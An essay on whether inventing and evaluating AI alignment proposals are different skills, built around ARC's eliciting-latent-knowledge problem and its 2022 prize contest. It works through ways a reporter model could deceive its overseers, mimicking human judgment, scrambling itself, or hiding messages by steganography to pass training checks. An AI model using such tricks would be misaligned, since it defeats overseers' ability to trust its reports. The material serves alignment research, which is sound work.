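# Producing new AI alignment proposals and evaluating them: whether these are different skills, and which can be trained

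## What is an alignment proposal, and what does it mean to build or break one?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. An alignment proposal is a specific scheme for doing this, usually a training procedure. It specifies the data a model learns from and the behaviour the training rewards, and it comes with an argument that the resulting model will behave as intended. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Other proposals began as theory, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

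Somebody has to come up with an alignment proposal, and somebody has to work out whether it would succeed. In most of engineering, experiments can do much of the second task. In alignment they often can't, so people have to reason about proposals on paper. It therefore matters whether inventing and judging proposals take the same skill, and whether practice improves either.

### Why experiments often cannot settle the matter

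Many proposals target AI systems more capable than the people supervising them, but researchers can only experiment on the systems they have. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the field was still working "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what models produced. He expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people can't do that.

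Testing a scheme on a weaker model only partly solves this problem. For schemes meant to make a model answer truthfully, Holden Karnofsky points out in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that truthful answers differ from the answers a human judge would give only when humans don't understand everything going on. A good scheme and a bad one could therefore pass the same tests. An experimenter can design a test to fool the judges, but only with tricks that a human could devise.

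Not all alignment research is in this position. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some of it aims to change a measured quantity, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Some looks like ordinary experimental science. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, and he includes the early papers on debate in this group. He also notes that some of this work becomes testable as models improve.

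### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard example. A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and actuators too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge which forecast videos look good, and the system then searches for actions whose forecasts people judge to be good.

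People are judging the video rather than the room itself. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), imagines a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The footage looks perfect, so the plan gets the top rating. A powerful enough search could find plans that fake the footage without a thief, using methods no human viewer could follow. More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because sophisticated enough plans might defeat any number of sensors, and because an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against his own security system is in an unstable position.

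But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering in its internal state, because otherwise it could not correctly forecast that the camera will show a diamond after the diamond is gone. This representation is part of the predictor's latent knowledge. The setup therefore includes a second component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the reporter to answer truthfully, even where no person can check.

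### One round of the game

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) approaches its problem as a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training scheme. The breaker looks for a counterexample, which is a concrete, consistent description of a possible world in which the scheme fails. One researcher can play both roles.

The builder's first, obvious proposal is to train the reporter on easy cases, because people can't label hard ones reliably. A weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough for people to spot, and people answer questions about what happened. The builder hopes that a reporter trained on these answers will still answer honestly in hard cases. This is reasonable because the predictor already models what is happening, and translating that model into human terms may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

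Now the breaker fills in a world. Suppose the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable depends on some of the others with certain probabilities, and suppose people reason with a different Bayes net. The predictor's might have a variable for what occupies each position (x, y, z) in space. A person's might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" or "out of the country". The builder's training could then produce either of two reporters:

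- The direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into human ones. It goes through the positions, finds the one that holds the diamond, and gives the matching answer.
- The human simulator makes no use of the predictor's conclusions about the room. It takes only the video and the actions, works out what a person watching would believe, and gives that as the answer.

Write T(x) for the translator's answer in case x, H(x) for the simulator's answer, and y(x) for the label a person gives. In every training case people understand what happened, so T(x) = H(x) = y(x), and the two reporters earn the same score. T(x) and H(x) differ when people can't detect the tampering, but the training data contain no such cases, so the score gives no reason to expect training to produce the translator rather than the simulator. If a labeller gets one training case wrong, H(x) = y(x) ≠ T(x) in that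 case, and the simulator scores better than the translator.

The builder can still challenge the story by asking for more detail and looking for a contradiction. If the builder finds none, they need a new scheme. Christiano and colleagues went through several more rounds without finding a scheme that survived, and ARC then opened the problem to the public in a contest with cash prizes.

The breaker's story only has to be logically and physically possible, so the breaker doesn't have to argue that real neural networks reason with Bayes nets. But the breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it has the information to answer correctly. A thief who swaps the real diamond for a fake and runs is a clear case, but if the thief replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, the right answer is no longer obvious.

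### The worst-case standard

Under these rules, which set a worst-case standard, a single bad case is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely the case. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes his aim as finding training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with a model strategically deceiving people and resisting correction.

One reason for such a harsh rule is that it lets researchers propose and discard ideas every day, since any failure story is enough to reject one. Karnofsky worries that alignment theory has no natural feedback loops, so a researcher could easily spend years on what he calls "fake progress". Christiano adds that it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to characterise how it would behave in practice. He also says the rule lets him reason about toy cases, since a good method should work there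 too. He and his co-authors reckon that they can examine many schemes on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They compare the method's role to that of proof in theoretical fields and experiment in empirical ones.

The ELK report begins with a different reason for assuming the worst, the fear that a scheme which works on human-level systems may break down soon afterwards, with too little time to find another. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, warns that people often conflate several distinct reasons for assuming the worst. The reason affects how to interpret a counterexample. It is mostly a prompt to try something better if the goal is speed, but a warning about what could happen if the concern is that future systems may really be that bad.

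Under this standard, a proposal can count as broken because it fails in some exotic possible world, even if it works on every system that anyone actually builds. Alexander warns his readers that many of the objections in the ELK report will seem speculative, nitpicky or bizarre, and adds that the report acknowledges this. Surviving such objections doesn't prove that a proposal works. Christiano expects at most a set of convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a failure story, followed by a great deal of experimental work. He put the chance of finding a strategy that even looks as if it works at 25–50%. A breaker can therefore reach a definite result, but a builder working on paper can at most produce a scheme that nobody has broken yet.

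### Refuting, checking and appraising

People use "evaluating a proposal" for several tasks that have less in common than the single word implies:

- Refuting is finding a counterexample. The breaker starts with the builder's scheme and nothing else, and has to come up with the human simulator.
- Checking is deciding whether a counterexample or argument that somebody else has offered is sound. The human simulator is already on the table, and the only issue is whether the story holds together.
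- Appraising is judging how novel and how promising a proposal is when nobody has either proved or refuted it.

The builder wants a proposal that works in every world the rules admit. The breaker tries to refute a proposal by finding an admitted world where it fails. Checking a refutation means deciding whether the rules admit the breaker's world and whether the proposal fails there. Appraisal means judging a proposal when the breaker has found no such world and nobody can prove that the proposal works in every admitted world. Refuting requires a search through an open-ended space of possibilities, so it looks much more like building than like checking.

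Checking also takes judgment. Christiano describes a failure story he wrote for a scheme that would search for models of the world that people can understand. In the story, an AI predicts everything by simulating physics at the level of atoms. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But he then found that a less extreme version of the story caused the same problem, so the objection stood. Still, people can often settle a particular case without a general rule for all cases. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, a member of the team wrote that the definitions felt a lot better for judging a given counterexample than they would as formal definitions.

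Appraising a proposal has no such fixed reference point. In a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike observed that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

One person may not be good at all three. Someone might fail for weeks to find a counterexample, then recognise it as sound within minutes of hearing it. Someone good at breaking proposals might judge poorly which unbroken ones deserve a year of work.

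This distinction matters for Leike's argument, in the same essay, that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains, and that people could therefore have AI systems generate alignment research while they concentrate on evaluating it. His formal example is NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify but, most computer scientists believe, not always quick to find. Verifying a given solution is checking, and so is reading a scoreboard to see who won a match. Comparing smartphones and reviewing conference papers are closer to appraising. Refuting hardly appears among his examples, but it does appear in his caveats, where he says that if an AI may have hidden a flaw in code that nobody can safely run, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. So even if he is right about all his checking examples, refuting an alignment proposal could still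 be about as hard as producing one.

### Difficulty, ability and teachability

Three questions about these tasks are easy to confuse: whether one is harder than another, whether they draw on different abilities, and whether people can learn to do them better. If a hundred researchers took a test of building and a test of refuting, differences in difficulty would appear in the average times or success rates, while evidence about abilities would come from comparing how the researchers ranked on each test. If the best builders were also the best breakers, that would suggest a shared ability, even if building took everyone ten times as long. Unrelated rankings would suggest separate abilities, but they could also result from noisy tests, since noise lowers any correlation.

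The ELK contest shows how easily these can be confused. According to Karnofsky, ARC ran it mostly to find people to hire, and entrants competed by proposing builder moves. A good entry is evidence that its author can build, but the results don't show whether the same person can refute other people's proposals, or whether the losing entrants could have learned to do as well.

Testing whether these skills can be taught requires a different experiment, in which some of the hundred researchers, picked at random, get training and the rest do not. Even then, higher scores on refuting proposals might not show that people had become better at finding new counterexamples, because the course might only have taught them the standard ones, especially the human simulator.

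## What does a person do when proposing a scheme, and when refuting one?

Researchers reuse counterexamples, so a breaker can start on a new proposal by trying those that defeated earlier ones. A few are now general enough to serve as templates. A builder's starting point is harder to identify. Christiano's essay on his research methodology describes the process in some detail.

### Proposing by repair

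Christiano alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. His first scheme is essentially the SmartVault without a reporter, where people rate the predicted videos. It can fail because the search can find a plan that fakes the footage.

His next scheme gives the human raters AI assistants to point out consequences of a plan that a person would miss. In the failure story for this scheme, a predictor has learned its model of the world over an enormous training run, and there may be no way to break that learning into pieces small enough for an assistant to redo and explain. His third scheme, imitative generalisation, therefore changes the training run to search only for models of the world that a person could understand and use to make the predictions.

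Each time, Christiano looks at what the failure story depended on and tries to design a scheme in which it can't happen. What he does on a given day depends on how things stand:

- If he has a class of schemes and no failure story, he looks for a story that defeats the whole class.
- If no such story comes to mind, he makes the scheme more specific, which makes failure stories easier to find. A fully precise scheme that he still can't break is ready for experiments.
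- If every scheme he knows looks doomed, he tries to think of a new one, using the stories that defeated the others.
- If nothing new comes to mind, he adds detail to the failure stories, in case one of them contradicts itself or something he knows about the world. He may then add an explicit assumption that rules a story out.
- If the stories survive as well, he tries to merge them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible in the worst case. He would count that as a second kind of success.

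The ELK report contains a longer run of repairs. The human simulator agrees with every label a person gives, so Christiano and colleagues' first repair was to get labels from somebody who knows more than the observer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them, while the observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong. The breaker's answer was a better simulator, which checks all hundred vulnerabilities but still knows only what people know. It does well in training but misses any tampering that relies on physics people haven't discovered.

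The builder next proposed having AI assistants teach the operator new science. But some kinds of knowledge might take less compute to acquire by training a predictor than by anything resembling science, so with a fixed amount of compute the predictor could still contain knowledge that the operator lacked. The builder then proposed imitative generalisation, which searches directly for the change to a person's model of the world that gives the best predictions. The breaker objected that the best model might have no variable for a diamond, so the person could label only the video.

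Most of these repairs follow fairly directly from the objection before them. If the bad reporter knows only what the labeller knows, the repair is to find a labeller who knows more. The breaker mostly answers by upgrading the simulated human to match. After these rounds the team decided that better data would not be enough, and turned to regularisers, which are extra terms in the training score that favour some reporters over others that give the same answers on the training data. This was a bigger step than any of the repairs, and it seems to have required noticing that the data schemes all scored the reporter only on its answers.

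### The same loop in computer science

Computer scientists use a similar loop to write programs automatically. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a person supplies a specification and a set of permitted programs, and software looks for a permitted program that meets the specification on every input:

1. Start with an empty list of test inputs.
2. Find a permitted program that works on every input in the list. If there is none, stop, because no permitted program can do the task.
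3. Search for an input on which this program fails.
4. If there is none, stop, because the program is correct.
5. Otherwise add the input to the list and go back to step 2.

Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, x and y. The first candidate might be "return x", which fails on (0, 1). The second might be "return y", which works on (0, 1) but fails on (1, 0). A third, which compares the numbers and returns the larger, works on both inputs and passes step 3.

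If we replace programs with training schemes and inputs with possible worlds, we get something close to Christiano's procedure, including its two kinds of success. Step 3 is weaker in alignment, though, because a breaker who runs out of ideas hasn't shown that no counterexample exists, while a program verifier can often prove that no bad input does.

The comparison doesn't explain how to do step 2, finding the next candidate. In program synthesis, somebody has defined the permitted programs in advance, often as a template with blanks to fill, so the software can search through them, but nobody has defined the set of possible training schemes. The loop gives the builder a growing list of worlds in which the next candidate must work, but no way to find that candidate. Christiano's advice is to study the old failure stories and try to design a scheme that handles them. This helps with repairing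 a scheme, but it doesn't explain how anyone thinks of rewarding an AI for arguing with another AI, or of searching over models of the world instead of plans.

Working through special cases is one possible source of ideas. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes later work that starts from a general conjecture. It says roughly that, for any neural network architecture, there is a way to estimate average behaviour from the network's internals at least as well as by running the network on random samples. The researchers take one quantity and one architecture at a time and look for the right way to estimate that quantity. They can compare each method with sampling, so they get a much clearer signal than a builder in the ELK game does.

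### Early game and late game

In Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, plans and objections start out informal and become formal later in the game. Demski, an alignment researcher, wants early counterexamples to rule out as many similar proposals as possible. If the builder offers a rough sketch and the breaker can only make a fiddly technical objection, Demski takes that as a good sign, since it suggests that the plan is plausible enough to be worth making precise. He acknowledges that a breaker may sense that the whole plan is doomed but find only small flaws. That breaker can still make slow progress by ruling out one version at a time.

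Breaking a proposal probably takes somewhat different strengths early and late in its development. Early on, the breaker has to see what a vague idea depends on, which the builder may not have noticed. Later, the builder has listed the assumptions, and much of the breaker's work is looking for a gap in an argument, which is closer to checking a proof. The builder's work also shifts, from having an idea to finding definitions that make it exact.

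Demski sees the game as cooperative, with builder and breaker mapping the same space of proposals and each mainly responsible for avoiding a different kind of mistake. In the comments, the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected that the game pushes people into a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He argued that a builder who hears that an AI might model its own training process tends to abandon simple reinforcement learning and invent something complicated. Turner would rather find out which training conditions lead an AI to model its training.

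Demski replied that the builder can make this argument within the game, and can also run an experiment. Turner accepted that his complaint was about the game as he remembered people playing it. They still disagreed about how much experiments on present systems could settle, because Demski doubts that the results would carry over to much more capable ones. Their exchange suggests that, besides proposing and refuting, a person needs skill in deciding whether an objection justifies giving up on an idea.

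### Refuting by template

The contest rules, Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, give the most general template for refuting a scheme, which is the idea that you "get what you train for". Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. The breaker supposes that the model chooses its outputs to minimise the loss, then looks for a way it could do that without doing what the designers wanted. The builder can reply that training wouldn't produce such a model, perhaps because a regulariser works against it, or that the scheme is safe even if it does.

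*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* explains why this works so often. Any feedback that fits the lesson people are trying to teach also fits a detailed model of the process that produces the feedback. Two examples are the human simulator and wireheading, where an AI takes control of its own reward signal. Demski warns against reading such objections as predictions. If a plan relied on an AI wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

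A template still needs filling in. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that one could always say the designers had overlooked some circumstance in which the model did something terrible. Christiano agreed that he starts from roughly that story, but he wants to know why the model does the terrible thing. He usually first describes a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, then adds detail until he is fairly convinced that someone could fill in the rest. He conceded that this takes discretion, and the reader still didn't feel able to apply the method.

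### The random seed, worked through

Suppose a camera shows the same diamond in two worlds. In the first the diamond is safe, and in the second a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that the human simulator, when asked whether the diamond is still there, answers "yes" in both worlds because a viewer would see no difference. The direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. So the builder makes a proposal that sounds quite reasonable, which is to add a regulariser that rewards reporters whose answers vary more.

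The breaker looks for a reporter that varies its answers without telling the truth. This reporter first works out what a person watching the video would believe, as a set of possible worlds with a probability for each. Then it scrambles the predictor's internal state into a number between 0 and 1, which behaves like a random draw, and uses that number to pick one of those worlds. It answers every question as if that world were the real one.

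Suppose 1,000 cases have identical footage, thieves have taken the diamond in 10 of them, and a viewer would put the chance of theft at 10%. When u is below 0.1, which happens about 100 times, the new reporter's answer is that the diamond is gone. Since u has nothing to do with where the diamond is, those 100 cases will include only about one of the ten real thefts. Entropy is one way to measure how much yes-or-no answers vary. It equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of "no" answers.

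| Reporter | "No" answers in 1,000 cases | Entropy | Real thefts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 bits | 0 of 10 |
| Direct translator | 10 | 0.08 bits | 10 of 10 |
| Random-seed reporter | about 100 | 0.47 bits | about 1 of 10 |

The random-seed reporter therefore scores better under the regulariser than the honest one. The builder might object that this depends on the numbers chosen, since the translator's answers would vary more if theft were common. But whenever a viewer would be unsure, the random-seed reporter could pick between "yes" and "no" worlds with equal probability, which gives one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer allows.

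Another version of the proposal, which rewards answers that change when the predictor's state z changes, does no better. A slight change to z alters the translator's answer only if the change concerns the diamond. The random-seed reporter draws a new answer whenever z changes, so with a 10% chance of "no", its answer flips in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases.

The breaker also has to show that ordinary training doesn't rule out the bad reporter. It doesn't, because people label only the cases they are sure about. In those cases the viewer's beliefs support a single answer, so u has no effect and the reporter's answer matches the label. Finally, the random-seed reporter is just the human simulator plus a small scrambling step, so if the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, the random-seed reporter is too.

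The natural fix is to reward only variation that is useful to another AI, but a reporter can then hide information in its choice of words.

### Obfuscation, and what the templates share

Other entrants reasoned that a human simulator must contain something like a model of human reasoning, because it works out what people would believe. They proposed training a second AI to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalising the reporter if this turned out to be easy. The Alignment Research Center answered with a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers but has parts that are hard to reuse. The second AI would find it easier to learn about people from scratch than to unscramble the reporter. This would take much weaker scrambling than the very strong forms cryptographers have studied for ordinary software.

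The same trick then defeated a different family of proposals. The human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it should work with almost any predictor. The ELK report had considered penalising reporters that do. The counterexample was a reporter that checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and misbehaves if it isn't. Two proposals addressed this by also penalising reporters that could easily be converted into ones that work with many predictors. Scrambling makes that conversion hard, so the reporter avoids the penalty.

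In the random-seed case and both scrambling cases, the breaker keeps the human simulator, adds a patch that gets it past the new test, and argues that the patched version is still cheaper than honesty. Write C(H) for the cost of the human simulator, in size or running time, and C(T) for the cost of the direct translator. The breaker needs

C(H) + C(patch) < C(T).

The contest rules let the breaker assume that the gap between C(H) and C(T) is as large as necessary, so any patch that adds only modestly to C(H) will do. A builder could therefore escape these refutations with a scheme whose test can be passed only by patches that add a lot to C(H). The Alignment Research Center said that if schemes that judge only behaviour were to surprise it, the most plausible way would be through a reliable method of making the loss computationally hard to game.

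### Does proposing have templates too?

Builders also reuse moves. One is to find something that the direct translator and the human simulator do differently, and penalise the simulator's version. Rewarding varied answers is one example. A cleverer proposal penalises reporters whose answers jump when the world has hardly changed. For example, a thief might commit a series of robberies, raising a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, until in the tenth robbery the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so the direct translator describes them in almost the same way, but the human simulator reports a theft in the ninth and says that all is well in the tenth.

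Second, the builder can limit the information the reporter gets, for instance by compressing the predictor's state so that it no longer reveals what a person would see. Third, the builder can train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. The first predictor is so simple that honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions about it, and the builder hopes that each small update will keep the reporter honest.

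The builder's moves may be as general as the breaker's. They apply to many problems besides ELK, and the Alignment Research Center remarked that it had underestimated how much independent proposals would converge. If builders and breakers both rely on standard moves, much of what looks like talent in either role could be familiarity with those moves.

The other reading is that a builder's template leaves the hard part undone. To use "penalise a difference", the builder must still find a measurable property on which honest reporters score better than every dishonest one, which is nearly the original problem. The refuter's template, "scramble the bad reporter", is much closer to a finished refutation.

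The second reading fits the ELK record better, but breakers didn't refute every proposal with a template. To answer the continuity proposal, someone had to notice that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the world it describes. The Alignment Research Center also said it wasn't clear that its counterexample to the compression proposal was computationally feasible.

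The worst-case standard also favours the breaker. If a scheme had to work only on the systems people are likely to build, the breaker would have to argue that sentence-like predictors are likely, and the continuity proposal might do fairly well. So the breaker having better templates doesn't mean that refuting takes less ability than proposing.

### Criticism without a prompt

All of these breakers had a proposal in front of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses finding problems without one in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that a core alignment researcher needs to be able to write this list from scratch with no prompting, and that nobody can become one just by reading it and agreeing. He says he doesn't know how to train this ability in others, and he believes it is also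 needed to find and fix the flaws in his own list.

The people Yudkowsky describes as nodding along are, at best, checking arguments that somebody else has found. The ability he wants is closer to refuting, but it also includes noticing that there is something to refute. He thinks builders need this ability as well as breakers, so that they look for the flaws in their own plans. He objects to people who think their job is to propose solutions and somebody else's is to prove them wrong.

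Yudkowsky's evidence is that nobody else published such a list in the years before he did. This is weak evidence about ability, because others may have known the difficulties and seen little point in writing them all down, or disagreed that they were lethal. He considers whether somebody had the knowledge but couldn't write it up comprehensibly, though he isn't hopeful about that. Researchers did respond at length, including Christiano later that month and members of DeepMind's alignment team in August, but they had all read the list, so their responses can't show what they would have written without it.

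Christiano's earlier work is a better test of whether only one person could do this, and it counts somewhat against that idea. He was already publishing failure stories about his own schemes before Yudkowsky's list appeared. They cover a narrower subject than the list, but they are the kind of self-criticism Yudkowsky was asking for. The contest rules also encouraged this self-criticism by advising anyone who proposed a regulariser to try it on at least one concrete case with all the known difficulties.

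Demski's version of the game suggests a different reply to Yudkowsky's objection about leaving criticism to others. Builders can still care about flaws when the work is divided, because both players want a plan that holds up, and in Christiano's case one person plays both parts.

Templates make it harder to say whether someone found a flaw unprompted. A researcher who has learned the random-seed trick and applies it to a new regulariser has found a flaw that nobody pointed out, but already knew what to look for. Testing Yudkowsky's claim would require asking people to identify a plan's difficulties before showing them any objections, and using a plan whose main flaw fits no template they know.

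## What happened in the ELK contest and in other contests for alignment proposals?

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to play the builder for prize money. An entry had to describe a training scheme that survived every counterexample ARC had published so far, so that the breaker would need a new one, but it didn't have to solve the problem. ARC offered $5,000 for any scheme that met this standard, and $50,000 for one that it had not considered and found promising enough, or that could only be broken with a new idea. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it had already had, and for proposals that came with a new counterexample or clarified some part of the problem.

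Entrants had to assume all the known difficulties at once, or argue that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other. One difficulty was that it might be impossible to detect the tampering after it ended. ARC could also add difficulties during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, it could post the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to overcome.

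Entrants could email a rough outline to find out whether it was likely to qualify. They could also submit a vague idea if they included a counterexample that ruled out all ideas of that kind.

### The results

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged the entries that arrived before 14 January separately. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes for eight of them, though it lists only seven names. Karnofsky would have received another $15,000, but he couldn't take it because he sat on ARC's board.

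The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in the ELK contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won $50,000. That is roughly one prize for every six proposals. A proposal could win without solving the problem, since it only had to force ARC to come up with a new counterexample.

ARC said that several entries contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to it, but that most explored approaches it had also considered. It sorted about 90% of the entries into a handful of families, each with its own counterexample. Of the 29 names or teams on ARC's list of prize-winners, 16 appear under a single idea, which is to make the reporter useful to another AI.

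One explanation for this convergence is that there are only a few natural ideas to have. Another is that all the entrants had read the same long report, with its worked examples of builder moves, and the same guidance that better data probably wouldn't be enough and that ARC most wanted schemes that looked inside the model. We can't tell from the contest how much each explanation contributed, because nobody worked on the problem without the report.

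Convergence also means that a prize-winning idea may not be new to the field, but someone who independently arrives at an idea ARC had a year earlier has still shown that they can produce it. ARC allowed for this in its rules by paying for promising ideas it already knew.

No entry solved the problem. When a commenter asked where this left ELK, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, said that after about nine months of work the Alignment Research Center had mostly ruled out solving it with a simple trick but had not hit any fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three.

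### One family, move by move

Most of the winning entries tried to fix an earlier scheme that rewarded varied answers and failed against the random-seed reporter. These entries rewarded useful answers instead. A second model, the auxiliary, used the reporter's answers for some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal activations, and training rewarded the reporter when the auxiliary did well. In some entries, the auxiliary instead forecast future observations, tampered with sensors or defended them.

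This deals with the random-seed reporter if the auxiliary has limited computing power. The random-seed reporter's answers depend on the predictor's state, so an auxiliary with unlimited computing power could in principle work backwards from the answers to that state. A limited one can't, so it learns almost nothing from them, whereas an honest answer, such as that the diamond is gone, is useful to it straight away.

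The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could use steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Suppose a reporter has eight ways of phrasing "yes". Its choice of phrase can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while an honest answer about a theft that happens in 1% of cases carries only 0.08 bits on average. The reporter could therefore simulate a human, get every label right, and use its phrasing to pass on parts of the predictor's state. The auxiliary can easily learn this code because it isn't scrambled.

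Fixing the phrasing doesn't close every channel. There are also questions whose answers people don't know, so training has no labels for them and the reporter can answer however it likes. With n such yes-or-no questions, arbitrary answers can carry n bits. If the true answer to question i is "no" with probability pᵢ, honest answers carry at most

H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(pₙ) ≤ n,

where H is the entropy formula from the random-seed example. The two sides are equal only if every true answer is as likely to be "yes" as "no". With twenty questions whose true answer is "no" 1% of the time, honesty carries at most 1.6 bits and arbitrary answers carry up to 20.

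ARC thought that channels like these would essentially always exist, so the breaker could use the counterexample without making extra assumptions. Proposals that failed on this counterexample received at most an honourable mention.

The prize-winning versions tried to close both channels. Some removed the phrasing from the answers, or asked only questions with a few possible answers. Others required the answers to be consistent with each other. If a reporter uses its answers to "is the diamond on the pedestal?" and "is the pedestal empty?" as two separate bits of a message, it will sometimes answer "yes" to both, which training can penalise. To send a message under this requirement, a dishonest reporter has to find a whole possible world that fits the footage and whose description encodes the message. The auxiliary then has to decode it. That could take an enormous amount of computation.

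ARC conceded that there might be no practical way to do this in general, so it looked for cases where it would be easy. Its simplest example was the dark side of the moon. Nothing in the vault depends on what is happening there, so a reporter can describe it in whatever way suits the code and never contradict itself. A builder can fix this by leaving out questions that are obviously irrelevant. But if the camera may have been hacked, the footage is weak evidence about the room too, and the reporter can invent details about the room that carry the message. Its answer about whether anyone tampered with the camera also becomes part of the code.

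This time ARC awarded prizes because it regarded its counterexample as a substantial extra assumption about the world. It had objections to both the simple version and the fixed version, but an entry earned $5,000 or more, rather than $1,000, when the breaker had to assume more. In terms of the earlier inequality, the winners had made C(patch) much larger, and ARC had to suppose that a patch with a small C(patch) still existed.

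An entrant who closed the phrasing channel first had to think of the attack or learn about it from ARC's replies. Either way, someone had to do some refuting before an entry in this family could win.

### An argument with the breaker

Several entrants disputed ARC's verdicts in the comments. One prize-winner had also submitted a scheme that worked backwards. Instead of getting an answer A from the predictor's state z and a question Q, the entrant wanted to train a model to generate z from Q and A. To answer a new question, the system would try each possible answer and choose the one that maximises

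P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A).

The entrant hoped that training would result in a direct route from the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond. The dishonest route is longer, because the model first has to identify every situation where a person would say "diamond", including the one with a screen in front of the camera.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had classed this proposal with schemes that make the reporter useful to another AI, which steganography defeats. The entrant pointed out that hiding messages wouldn't help here, because training scores the model on how accurately it predicts z, and a secret code would only make those predictions worse. ARC replied that it might have misunderstood the proposal, and after several more exchanges it emerged that the ARC researcher had been looking at a different submission by the same person. The researcher agreed that this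 version seemed more promising than those steganography could defeat. He then sketched a new counterexample, which he said was not yet formal, in which the model fills in the state piece by piece and stops trusting the human's answer once it has generated signs of tampering.

The scheme may well fail, but ARC's first refutation did not address the scheme as proposed, and it was the builder who noticed. The contest had no third party to check refutations.

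### Time and background

Under *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, people described how long they had spent and what they had managed.

| Background | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: almost no formal technical education, but many conversations about AI safety | 20–30 hours | Proposals ARC valued at $15,000 |
| A manager with some machine learning experience and no technical safety research | About a week | A scheme that beat the report's counterexamples to regularisers but fell to a very similar one |
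| A commenter with a lot of background in computer science, machine learning and alignment | About 5 hours on the report, then 1 hour | A rough proposal with a counterexample |
| A machine learning engineer with some exposure to alignment and computer security | 2 hours | Two schemes and no counterexamples |

An ARC employee suggested, as a rule of thumb, that someone with a technical degree and no experience of alignment would look like a pretty good fit for the field if they could produce a decent proposal in about 30 hours, with ten spent on the report, ten resolving confusions and ten looking for an idea. Someone who had already thought a good deal about alignment should need two to eight hours, and many existing researchers would probably need less than one. The employee added that failing to do this didn't show that a person was a bad fit.

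Thinking of an idea seems to have been the quick part. Cotra, who co-wrote the report, said her initial idea took less than half an hour. She guessed that, starting from the finished report, she would have needed about ten hours to find an equally good idea and another ten to turn it into an algorithm with a counterexample. Even then, she gave herself only a 50% chance of winning $5,000. The engineer in the table thought of the two schemes so easily that they suspected they had misunderstood the problem. The manager's scheme also suggests that the hard part was finding an idea that slightly adjusted versions of the old counterexamples didn't defeat.

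The experienced commenter's account is the most direct evidence on whether building and breaking are different skills. They said they relied heavily on their expertise to understand the report and find the counterexample, but not much during the hour they spent producing the proposal. If that is typical, refuting proposals depends more on specialist knowledge than producing them does. But this is one person's impression of their own thinking, and people are often unaware of the knowledge they use when an idea comes to them. The commenter also hadn't checked whether the proposal survived the counterexamples that existed at the time, so it may not have met the contest's standard. ARC's estimates that experienced researchers can produce a decent proposal in under an hour and that newcomers need thirty hours suggest that background does help with producing proposals, though most of the time saved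 could come from not having to learn the rules.

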